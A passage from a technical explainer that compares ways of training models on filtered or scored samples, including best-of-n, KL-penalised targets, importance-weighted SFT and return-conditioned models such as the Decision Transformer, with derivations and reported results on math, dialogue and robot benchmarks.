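With a pass-or-fail score, each of the three targets multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by one factor and that of every failed attempt by another, so each preserves the odds among correct answers (for best-of-*n*, this requires breaking ties at random). The targets differ only in how often they fail. Filtering never fails, best-of-*n* fails with probability $(1-p)^n$, when all $n$ rollouts fail, and the penalised policy sometimes fails at any $\beta$ above zero. From a success rate of 10%, $\beta = 1$ raises it only to 23%, while $\beta \approx 0.27$ raises it to 81% and gives the same policy as best-of-16.

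Graded scores pull the targets apart. Take a sentence with three possible translations:

| Translation | Score | Old policy | Keep scores above 0.5 | Best-of-4 | KL penalty, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 60% | 35% | 43% |
| C | 0.7 | 20% | 40% | 59% | 47% |

Under the threshold, B remains more likely than C, although C scored higher, because both passed and the old policy gave B a higher probability. Best-of-4 makes C the most likely. If C's score rises from 0.7 to 1.0, the threshold and best-of-4 columns stay the same, since C was already above the threshold and the best. Under the KL penalty, C's probability rises to 80%. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, while the KL-penalised target also depends on their size.

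A developer can also weight each attempt by its score. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the target is then proportional to the old policy times the score. If scores are either 0 or 1, this target is again $\pi_+$. In the translation example, the target probabilities are 24% for A, 43% for B and 33% for C, a much smaller change than the exponential makes.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

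Researchers often compare training methods by how much score they gain for a given KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, many papers have used the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is exact if every attempt has its own score and a vanishingly small probability. Each attempt then has a rank $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and the old policy's ranks are spread evenly. Best-of-*n* multiplies the density at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is

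$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound for real models. It assumes that a larger batch can always contain a better outcome. If the best outcome already has a substantial probability, extra rollouts mostly repeat it, and the policy stops moving.

With a success rate of 0.1 and $n = 16$, the chance that all 16 rollouts fail is $0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$, so best-of-16 succeeds about 81% of the time. All correct attempts tie, so the calculation needs only two outcomes, success and failure:

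$$0.815 \log\frac{0.815}{0.1} + 0.185\log\frac{0.185}{0.9} \approx 1.71 - 0.29 = 1.42 \text{ nats}$$

The formula gives $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats, about 30% too high. The gap grows with $n$. The true divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/p) \approx 2.30$ nats, which is the divergence of $\pi_+$. The formula passes that limit at $n = 27$ and keeps rising.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when different attempts get different scores and $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely attempt is far below 1, so that attempts almost never repeat. Long answers seldom repeat word for word, but a pass-or-fail verifier violates the first condition because it gives every correct answer the same score. A paper that uses the formula with such a verifier will overstate how far best-of-*n* has moved the model, and so make best-of-*n* look worse than it is when methods are compared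 at equal divergence.

### Why imitation raises the expected score

Reinforcement learning directly optimises the expected score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses older results from robotics and reinforcement learning to show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on $J$. The derivation has three steps.

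1. Rewrite the expectation in terms of the old policy's rollouts, weighting each by how much more likely the new policy makes it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

This requires the old policy to give some probability to everything the new one might write.

2. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Apply this to the ratio:

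$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right) r(x,y)\right]$$

3. With scores of 0 and 1, failed attempts vanish from the expectation, and a fraction $p$ of the rollouts remains:

$$J(\theta) \ge p\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_+}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_+}[\log \pi_0(y \mid x)]\Big)$$

Only the middle term depends on $\theta$, and it is the negative of the SFT loss. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected score.

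Presentations of this result often drop the constants, which is fine for training because they don't affect the gradient. Without the constants, though, the inequality is trivial, because a log-probability is never positive and the expected score is never negative.

With the constants included, the bound is exact at the start of training, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_0$ and both sides equal $p$. If $p = 0.1$ and the model then fits the data perfectly, it always succeeds, so $J = 1$, but the bound guarantees only $0.1 \times (1 + 2.30) = 0.33$. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data, because the inequality in step 2 is exact only when the ratio is 1.

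The looseness does no harm in this example, because $\pi_+$ maximises the true expected score as well as the bound. It matters when the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Qin and Springenberg give the example of two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and the right one always gives a reward of 1. The old policy pulls each equally often, so the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls. SFT on these successes gives a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, while the best policy always pulls the right lever and gets 1.

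The filter has removed the failures that would have shown that the left lever is unreliable. The same problem arises when an agent's tools or surroundings respond unpredictably, or when a model's verifier is noisy.

### Weighting the successes

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution, $q$, and apply the inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$ instead of $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$:

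$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right) r(x,y)\right]$$

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) multiplies the loss on each kept attempt by a weight, $q/\pi_0$. When $q = \pi_0$, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary SFT. If $q$ follows the current policy, the bound becomes exact, and its gradient equals the gradient of the expected score.

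In the two-lever example, the policy starts to favour the right lever. This raises the weight on right pulls, which makes the policy favour that lever more, until it pulls nothing else. The weights recover some of the information lost by discarding the failures. The old policy pulled both levers equally often, but the right one appears twice as often among the successes, so its success rate must be twice as high.

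The same feedback can also change the odds between two equally correct answers. The weights can become very large, because the weight of a whole attempt is the product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore take $q$ from a slightly older copy of the model and clip or smooth the ratios, which makes training more stable but the bound somewhat looser.

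They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is three problems. The model scored 64.1% against 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 94.8% against 94.4% on a set of 500 problems from MATH.

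The AIME advantage did not hold on the first AIME paper of 2025, where the ordinary SFT model solved one more problem. In the model card, Qin and Springenberg report 53.3% for their model, against 60.0% for the ordinary SFT model, apparently with a technique that forces it to reason for longer.

This experiment also fits the theory only loosely. The traces came from another model, named in the paper as Gemini Flash, whose probabilities were not available. Qin and Springenberg used the starting model in place of $\pi_0$, so the weights measured how far training had moved the model, not how far the model was from the source of the data. In simulated robot control, they estimated $\pi_0$ by first fitting a policy to all the recorded data. On mixed-quality data for a walking robot, SFT that counted the best attempts more than once scored 66.2, and weighting raised this to 75.8. On expert data,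 weighting made almost no difference.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, ran a test much closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each of 100,000 mathematics questions four times, then trained the same model on the roughly 140,000 correct attempts. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 24.0% with plain RFT, 31.9% with importance weighting, and 35.4% with their own method, which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives it.

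They also trained five models on solutions from an existing dataset. Weighting beat ordinary SFT on four of them, by half a point to 16 points, and the two largest gains were on Qwen mathematics models.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found no benefit from weighting outside mathematics. With Llama-2-7B, weighting scored 33.0% on medical questions and 25.7% on programming, against 33.4% and 26.4% for ordinary SFT. It also took 8.3 hours to train instead of 0.5. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method during training but ended with lower scores.

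All three papers propose a competing method, so the researchers had little reason to tune iw-SFT carefully. Even so, the gain over plain RFT in the test by Wu and colleagues is large, and the starting model generated the data in that test. The medical and programming tests used examples from other sources, so they are weaker evidence about training on a model's own successes.

### What another round adds

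In the ideal pass-or-fail case, a second round of training doesn't change the model. Every attempt already succeeds after the first round, so the filter keeps them all and the model learns to reproduce what it already does.

The other targets can keep moving with each round of training. Suppose a model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, and the developer then applies best-of-4 to the new model. The chance that a rollout scores no higher than $y$ goes from $F$ to $F^4$ in the first round and to $F^{16}$ in the second, so the result is the same as best-of-16 on the original model. With the KL penalty, the exponents add up across rounds if each round's penalty is measured from the latest policy, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.4$ match one at $\beta = 0.2$.

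Repetition also helps in the two-lever example. Each round of plain filtering doubles the odds of pulling the right lever, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. Expert iteration can therefore approach the best policy where a single round of SFT falls short.

In practice, the first round of pass-or-fail training never fits $\pi_+$ exactly, so later rounds can still improve the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* adds that training without negative examples keeps the model near the policy that generated its data, which limits progress until the developer draws new samples.

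There is probably more to gain from prompts that had no successes. The formula for $\pi_+$ gives a target for any prompt with $p > 0$, but a finite batch of rollouts may contain no successes to imitate. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight rollouts have a 0.8% chance of including a success. If training on other problems raises the success rate on this one to 5%, that chance rises to 34%, and the problem may enter the training data for the first time. This depends on generalisation between prompts, which the formulas for a single prompt leave out.

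Singh and colleagues found that three rounds worked slightly better than one larger round on competition mathematics. This result is consistent with this explanation, but better fitting could also account for it.

### How many samples it takes

Whether a prompt yields anything to imitate depends on *coverage*, the probability that the old policy gives to the behaviour the developer wants. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) work out how the resources needed for training depend on coverage. Their setting has no external verifier, so the score is the model's own log-probability for the whole response. They aim to train a model that puts most of its probability on $y^*(x)$, the most likely response under the old policy.

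They call this *sharpening*. It can't add information to the model, but it can let the model produce, with little computation, a response that previously took a lot of computation to find. Choosing the most likely token at each step often misses the most likely whole response, but it always finds $y^*(x)$ once that response has more than half of the total probability.

Sharpening raises the odds of more likely responses over less likely ones. With log-probability as the score and a KL penalty, the target is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ this squares every probability before rescaling, so odds of nine to one between the two solutions to the puzzle become 81 to one, whereas a pass-or-fail verifier would have left them unchanged.

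The theory measures coverage with the coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response always has a probability of 1/50, the coefficient is 50, which is also the average number of samples needed to see that response once. The coefficient is an average over prompts, so a few prompts where this probability is very low can dominate it. If $y^*(x)$ has a probability of 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.0001 on one, the coefficient is about 102.

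Suppose the developer takes $M$ prompts, draws $N = N^*\log(2/\delta)$ responses to each and fine-tunes on the likeliest of each batch. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, the share of prompts on which the trained model gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{M} + \frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}{N^*}$$

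where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. More prompts shrink the first term, and more responses per prompt shrink the second. Bringing the total below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$.

They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt and can only look up their likelihoods needs almost as many samples as imitating best-of-*n*. Imitating best-of-*n* therefore uses such samples almost as well as possible, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the best-of-*n* distribution.

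Two methods can improve on the limit. Drawing more responses on the prompts that need them reduces the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unfamiliar responses can avoid the dependence on coverage if the set of possible models has enough structure. SFT can't avoid that dependence, because it learns only from responses that the old policy produced.

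These theorems don't cover an external verifier, but part of the reasoning still applies if the success rate $p$ replaces the probability of $y^*(x)$. The chance that $N$ rollouts contain no success is $(1-p)^N$. For a 99% chance of at least one success, you need 44 rollouts if the success rate is 1 in 10, and about 4,600 if it is 1 in 1,000.

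## How is it related to models that are told which return to aim for?

A developer trains a *return-conditioned model* on every attempt, including the failures that would otherwise be discarded, and writes each attempt's score in front of it. To use the model, the developer writes a high score in front of a new task, and the model continues with the kind of attempt that followed high scores in training.

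The training loss is still cross-entropy on recorded actions. *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) groups this method with filtered and weighted imitation. All three turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, but they use the return differently. This method gives it to the model as an input, filtered imitation uses it to select the data, and weighted imitation uses it to weight the loss.

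### Writing the return into the data

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a network to predict the return that will follow an action. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the return an input and the action the output. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. Its agents receive commands such as "achieve a return of 50 in the next 100 steps". The network learns how probable each action was, given the current state, the return the agent went on to earn, and the number of steps in which it earned that return.

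With few enough states, you could find every recorded stretch that began in this state, lasted 100 steps and earned a return of 50, then count what share of them began with each action. Most exact combinations of state, length and return never occur in the data, so the network estimates these shares instead.

During training, the target return for each recorded attempt is the return it actually earned. Every recorded attempt is therefore usable, since one that earned 3 points is a correct example of how to earn 3, even if it is a poor example of how to earn 50.

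Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed sets of recorded trajectories, using the transformer architecture that language models are built on. Before each state and action they write the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards still to come. With rewards $r_1$ to $r_T$, the return-to-go at step $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

Suppose an agent has three errands worth one point each, and in a recorded attempt it completes the first and third. The rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the returns-to-go are 2, 1 and 1. The training sequence is 2, state, action, 1, state, action, 1, state, action.

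To get the best behaviour from the trained model, the developer starts with a target return of 3. After each action, the software subtracts any reward received, so the target drops to 2 if the first errand succeeds. If it fails, the target stays at 3 with only two errands left, and the model is asked for a return that no trajectory in its training data could have achieved from that point.

For a language model with a verifier, the only reward usually comes at the end. The return-to-go is then the same at every token, so one label at the start is enough.

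Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), gave a general form of the method. They maximise

$$\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)$$

where $\omega$ is any outcome that followed in the trajectory, such as a return or a place the agent reached. A plain network with two hidden layers did about as well as the transformer on simulated walking robots (54.7 against 57.0, where 100 is expert performance), so the method doesn't depend on the transformer.

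### Why this is the same operation as filtering

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model learns $P(a \mid s, g)$, the probability that the old policy $\pi_0$ took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return turned out to be $g$. Bayes' rule gives this probability in terms of the old policy, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022):

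$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(a, g \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The fraction is the chance of getting return $g$ after this action divided by the chance of getting it from this state in general. Actions that make the requested return more likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

The tree-search example had three openings for the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8. Suppose the old policy solves the puzzle after 40% of its 6 − 5 openings and 20% of its 5 − 3 openings. Its overall success rate is then 16%.

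| Opening | Old policy | Success afterwards | Request a return of 1 | Request a return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 6 − 5 = 1 | 30% | 40% | 75% | 21% |
| 5 − 3 = 2 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 19% |

For 6 − 5 = 1, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.16 = 0.75. Imitating only the successful attempts gives the same result, because 75% of them begin with 6 − 5 = 1.

The match holds for complete answers too. Multiply the formula over all the tokens of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, because the state after a token is simply the text so far. What remains is

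$$P(y \mid x, g) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(g \mid x, y)}{P(g \mid x)}$$

With a pass-or-fail score and a requested return of 1, the numerator is the score $r(x,y)$ and the denominator is the success rate $p$. The resulting distribution is $\pi_+$, the target of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The return-conditioned model can produce $\pi_+$ when a return of 1 is requested, while the fine-tuned model always produces it because filtering the training data builds that request into the weights.

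When scores are graded, imitating the best trajectories matches return conditioning only if the model is asked for a return of "at least $c$". A filter keeps every trajectory above a threshold, whereas a Decision Transformer is asked for one particular return. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on commands that specify a relation between a number and the return, and showed that this works on two small problems, choosing between levers and balancing a pole. Imitating the top 10% of trajectories amounts to the command "at least $c$", with $c$ set at the 90th percentile.

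Both methods also give credit to actions that succeeded by luck, a problem that *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines for Decision Transformers. Because both learn from whole trajectories, they generally can't join the good half of one trajectory to the good half of another.

### What the label adds

If the targets are identical, any advantage of the label has to come from finite data or from using more than one request.

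A return-conditioned model trains on every trajectory, while imitating the top tenth discards the rest. A model can still learn from a failed attempt what a tool returns or how a game's state changes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better when the discarded trajectories contain such information. However, a return-conditioned network has to learn a policy for every return instead of one, which may require a larger network.

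The label also lets the user change the target after training. Srivastava and colleagues asked a trained agent in a simulated moon-landing game for a range of returns, and its average returns correlated with the requested ones at about 0.98. Their algorithm combined conditioning with filtering, keeping only the best trajectories so far in its memory. They warn that an agent trained this way may stop responding to requests for low returns, and some of their agents did.

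A request can also exceed every return in the data. The formula is then undefined, because a return that never occurred has probability zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises. Srivastava and colleagues use such requests to explore. They take the highest-return episodes in the memory, ask for returns between the mean of those returns and one standard deviation above it, and add the resulting attempts to the memory. Like expert iteration, this generates new training data meant to improve on the old, but it requests high returns instead of running a search. Chen and colleagues found that on Seaquest, an Atari game, requesting a return above the best in the data could produce a higher score than any in the data.

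The requested return can be a poor predictor of the return the model achieves. Emmons and colleagues trained a simulated walker on a mixture of mediocre and expert trajectories. When they requested a return of 100, the walker achieved about 70, and when they requested 110, it achieved about 105. Whatever they requested, the achieved return matched one of the two groups in the data. They conclude that the network was imitating a subset of the demonstrations without explicit filtering.

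### Conditioning against the top per cent

Chen and colleagues tested this equivalence by training an imitator on only the 10%, 25% or 40% of the data with the highest returns and comparing it with the Decision Transformer. In the table, 100 is an expert's score on the robot tasks and a professional player's score on the Atari games.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
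|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (average of 8 datasets) | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the robot tasks, imitating the top 10% of the data worked as well as conditioning on return. (The eight scores listed for the Decision Transformer average 54.9, not 56.1, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) Filtering did badly on Atari, where the dataset was about 500,000 steps, 1% of a much larger recording, so the top tenth was only 50,000 steps. Imitating all the data beat every filter on all four games, which suggests that the filtered models mainly lacked data. The Decision Transformer could use both the return labels and all the data, and it came first on three of the four games, though its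 Breakout score varied by nearly 100 points between runs.

The Decision Transformer paper also used a puzzle in which an agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. All the training data came from random actions. With 1,000 trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, and a model that imitated only the successful trajectories succeeded 69.9% of the time. With 10,000, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. A model that imitated all the trajectories succeeded less than 2% of the time in both cases.

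Chen and colleagues describe top-per-cent imitation as unrealistic because choosing the best percentage requires trials in the environment. Return conditioning has the same problem, since the developer has to choose which return to request. Emmons and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, tuned this number for every task.

Filtering looked stronger when Emmons and colleagues tuned it as carefully as their own method. On the walking robots, imitating the top 10% of trajectories scored 56.2, between their method and the Decision Transformer. On mazes where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, imitating only the successes scored 41.4, against 25.6 for their return-conditioned network and 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. With a pass-or-fail reward, filtering for success and conditioning on it have exactly the same target, so the gap must come from how well the networks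 learned it. Conditioning on the goal's location instead of the return raised the score to 53.5.

### A test on dialogue

Language models complicate this because the developer can usually generate more data. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, ran the comparison on suggested replies for customer-service agents and similar tasks. A reply received a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human's reply according to an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. They trained a small model (82 million parameters) on human replies, used it to generate a fixed set of replies, scored these, and fine-tuned the model on them in several ways. The table shows the average reward after training on 80% of the generated data.

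| Training | Retail customer service | Travel and restaurants | Cinema tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies only | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.446 |
| Plus all generated replies | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.450 |
| Plus top-scoring replies | 0.307 | 0.179 | 0.453 |
| Plus all replies, labelled by return | 0.321 | 0.171 | 0.460 |

Labelling did better on two datasets and filtering on the third. The differences are small, and the paper elsewhere gives the labelled model's score on the retail data as 0.314, so a gap of 0.014 may not be meaningful. With only 20% of the generated data, labelling did better on all three datasets, by 0.018, 0.020 and 0.005. This fits the Atari results, where discarding data hurt most when there was little of it. With a larger model (355 million parameters), the gap on the retail data shrank to 0.003 (0.334 against 0.331).

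Human raters scored 100 replies from each method on a scale from 1 to 3. For similarity to the real reply, the labelled model averaged 2.36, the filtered model 2.27 and the original 1.98. Both improvements over the original were statistically significant, but Sodhi and colleagues did not report a test of the difference between the labelled and filtered models.

The third method was ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), which trains a critic to estimate the value of each possible next token. Sodhi and colleagues found that it worked better for ranking replies than for writing them, so they compared it only as a ranker of the original model's replies. It scored highest on the retail data (0.285, against 0.266 for the filtered model and 0.257 for the labelled one) and about the same as the labelled model on cinema tickets. This shows that a critic can choose well among finished replies, but the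 comparison didn't test whether it would write better ones.

PPO, an online reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored below the labelled model on all three datasets and was unstable in training. It also took 1.95 hours per pass through the data, compared with 1.24 for labelling and 0.48 for filtering.

### A test on mathematics

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) make the most informative comparison for reasoning in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are old and weak by today's standards, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. All the methods started from a model fine-tuned on human solutions.

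For expert iteration, they drew 96 samples per question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on them, stopping after two rounds because accuracy had levelled off. For return conditioning, they took solutions from the best expert-iteration model and labelled each step by having that model finish the solution several times from that point. A step counted as good if at least half of the continuations reached the right answer, and as bad otherwise. They balanced the good and bad data, then asked the trained model for a good step each time it wrote a line.

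The table gives accuracy for a single greedy answer and *pass@96*, the share of problems that at least one of 96 samples solves.

| Method | Greedy, 7B | Greedy, 13B | pass@96, 7B | pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Expert iteration | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Return conditioning | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
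| PPO, also rewarding steps that match a reference solution | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| PPO, final reward with a learned reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| PPO, step rewards from a learned reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Return conditioning scored three points below expert iteration on the smaller model and two points below on the larger, even though its data came from the expert-iteration model. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gap is not decisive, but return conditioning scored lower in all four columns.

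Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned what separates good steps from bad ones. When they let it write its own labels, it often wrote "bad", followed by a perfectly valid step and then a correct final answer. The labels it was trained on may be partly to blame, because "bad" sometimes meant only "difficult", as it can in labels taken from a search tree.

Havrilla and colleagues also tried one label per solution instead of one per step, starting from a weaker 7B model that scored 0.17 after one round of expert iteration. Return conditioning scored 0.18 with either 100 or ten good solutions for each bad one, but 0.15 with equal numbers. The best mixtures were therefore close to plain imitation of successes. They suspect that a larger model or an easier task would give better results.

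The size of the training signal may also matter. A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit, so using it perfectly lowers a model's loss on a whole solution by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Over a solution of 200 tokens, that is about 0.0035 nats per token, so a model that ignores the label has only slightly higher loss. With a 50% success rate, filtering requires a shift of the same size, but the shift is in the model's default behaviour and doesn't depend on one particular token. When a model is trained on equal numbers of labelled good and bad examples, changes to its default behaviour cancel out, leaving only what the network has learned to associate with the label.

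Havrilla and colleagues offer two explanations for why PPO did no better than expert iteration. The first is that a written token always has the same effect on the text, so PPO has no randomness to average over, and imitation works best in that setting. The second is that none of the methods explored far beyond what the model could already do. After two passes through the human solutions instead of four, the SFT model had lower greedy accuracy (0.36) but higher pass@96 (0.76). Half of expert iteration's apparent eight-point gain in pass@96 therefore came from comparing it with an overtrained model. PPO starting from the two-pass model reached a greedy accuracy of 0.43 and a pass@96 of 0.80.

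The remaining results support the same conclusion. Without any human solutions, PPO and expert iteration were within a point of each other in greedy accuracy on GSM8K (0.32 and 0.31 for the smaller model), while expert iteration scored much higher on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems (0.58 against 0.44). PPO needed about 60,000 rollouts to reach its best score and expert iteration needed about ten times as many, but both took about a day. Cutting expert iteration to four samples per question reduced its total rollouts to PPO's level and lowered its accuracy by a few points.

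Havrilla and colleagues also tried training PPO on only the highest-scoring rollouts in each group. Most settings made the model worse, and they settled on sampling four rollouts and keeping all four. PPO can learn from failed rollouts by lowering their probability, so filtering them out removes examples it could learn from.

### Quality labels in language-model training

Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, is return conditioning with newly generated data. It sorts a model's samples into bands by score, puts a token for the band in front of each sample, trains on all of them and then prompts the model with the top band's token. It repeats this process with new samples. This repetition distinguishes it from the Decision Transformer, just as it distinguishes expert iteration from a single round of filtering. Sodhi and colleagues compared Quark with the Decision Transformer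 on 20% of their retail data. The two performed about equally in the early passes, and Quark was ahead by the fifth. The researchers attribute this to the new samples, which contain more good examples as the policy improves, and expect the benefit to depend on how often the original model already produces good replies.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues moved the labels into pretraining. They automatically scored each segment of the training text, marked it as good or bad, and then asked the trained model for good text. They compared this with four alternatives, including leaving out the bad text. Labelling gave the best balance between avoiding unwanted text, such as insults or personal details, and keeping the model's general abilities. It reduced the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten.

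Labels did much better here than on GSM8K, and the Bayes formula suggests why. The label changes the policy only where the model can distinguish continuations by how likely they are to lead to a good score. Insults are visible in the words, whereas a wrong step in arithmetic can look just like a right one. Filtering also discards more useful information in pretraining, because a model can still learn grammar and facts from an offensive paragraph. It can probably learn little from a failed solution to a word problem that it couldn't learn from a successful one.

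### Do the models deliver the return they are asked for?

Early findings were encouraging. Besides the moon-landing result, Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns on every task they tried, and an almost perfect match on some. Later findings are less favourable. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several return-conditioned models on simulated robots, requesting returns from the lowest to the highest. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer's typical gap (root mean square) between requested and achieved returns averaged 21.4 points across nine datasets. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the request had almost no effect.

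The error measure also counts requests for returns the model cannot reach. On data from a mediocre HalfCheetah policy, the Decision Transformer scores about 42.6 at best. If the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that met every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on the rest would have an error of about 25, and one that always scored 42.6 would have an error of about 30. The measured error was 29.2, so the model largely ignored the request. But nearly all of its training data came from a single policy, which gave it few examples of how to earn other returns.

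To fix this, Yang and Zhang train a second network to estimate the value of each action, and penalise the model whenever a request for a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or the reverse. The average error fell to 9.0. On the mediocre HalfCheetah data it fell to 12.4, while the best score rose to 65.3. A model that met every request up to 65.3 would have an error of about 12, so the new model seems to meet nearly every request up to its best score.

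Two other methods in the comparison, QT and QCS, use value estimates to push the model towards the best action. They scored far higher than the Decision Transformer when asked for a high return, but followed requests less closely, with average errors of 34.2 and 32.8. Yang and Zhang explain that these methods favour high-value actions whatever the request. That is a serious fault in a robot that should sometimes walk slowly, but it doesn't matter if the developer only asks for the highest return.

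## When does imitating the best trajectories fail where other offline methods succeed?

Filtered imitation and return-conditioned models both evaluate an action by its trajectory's total return, so they penalize good steps in failed attempts and reward bad steps in successful ones. Value-based methods instead estimate the worth of each action separately. Like return-conditioned models, they belong to *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Value-based methods are harder to train than an imitator, but on some datasets they find a good policy where imitating the best trajectories gives a bad one, however much data there is.

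### How to value a single action

A value-based method learns a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two common ways to learn one for a language model. The simpler way, Monte Carlo estimation, trains a network to predict the return that followed each recorded action. If the same action led to different returns, the network learns their average.

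The other way, *temporal-difference learning*, looks one step ahead and relies on the network's own estimate for the rest. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, give the usual form, in which the network learns to predict the target

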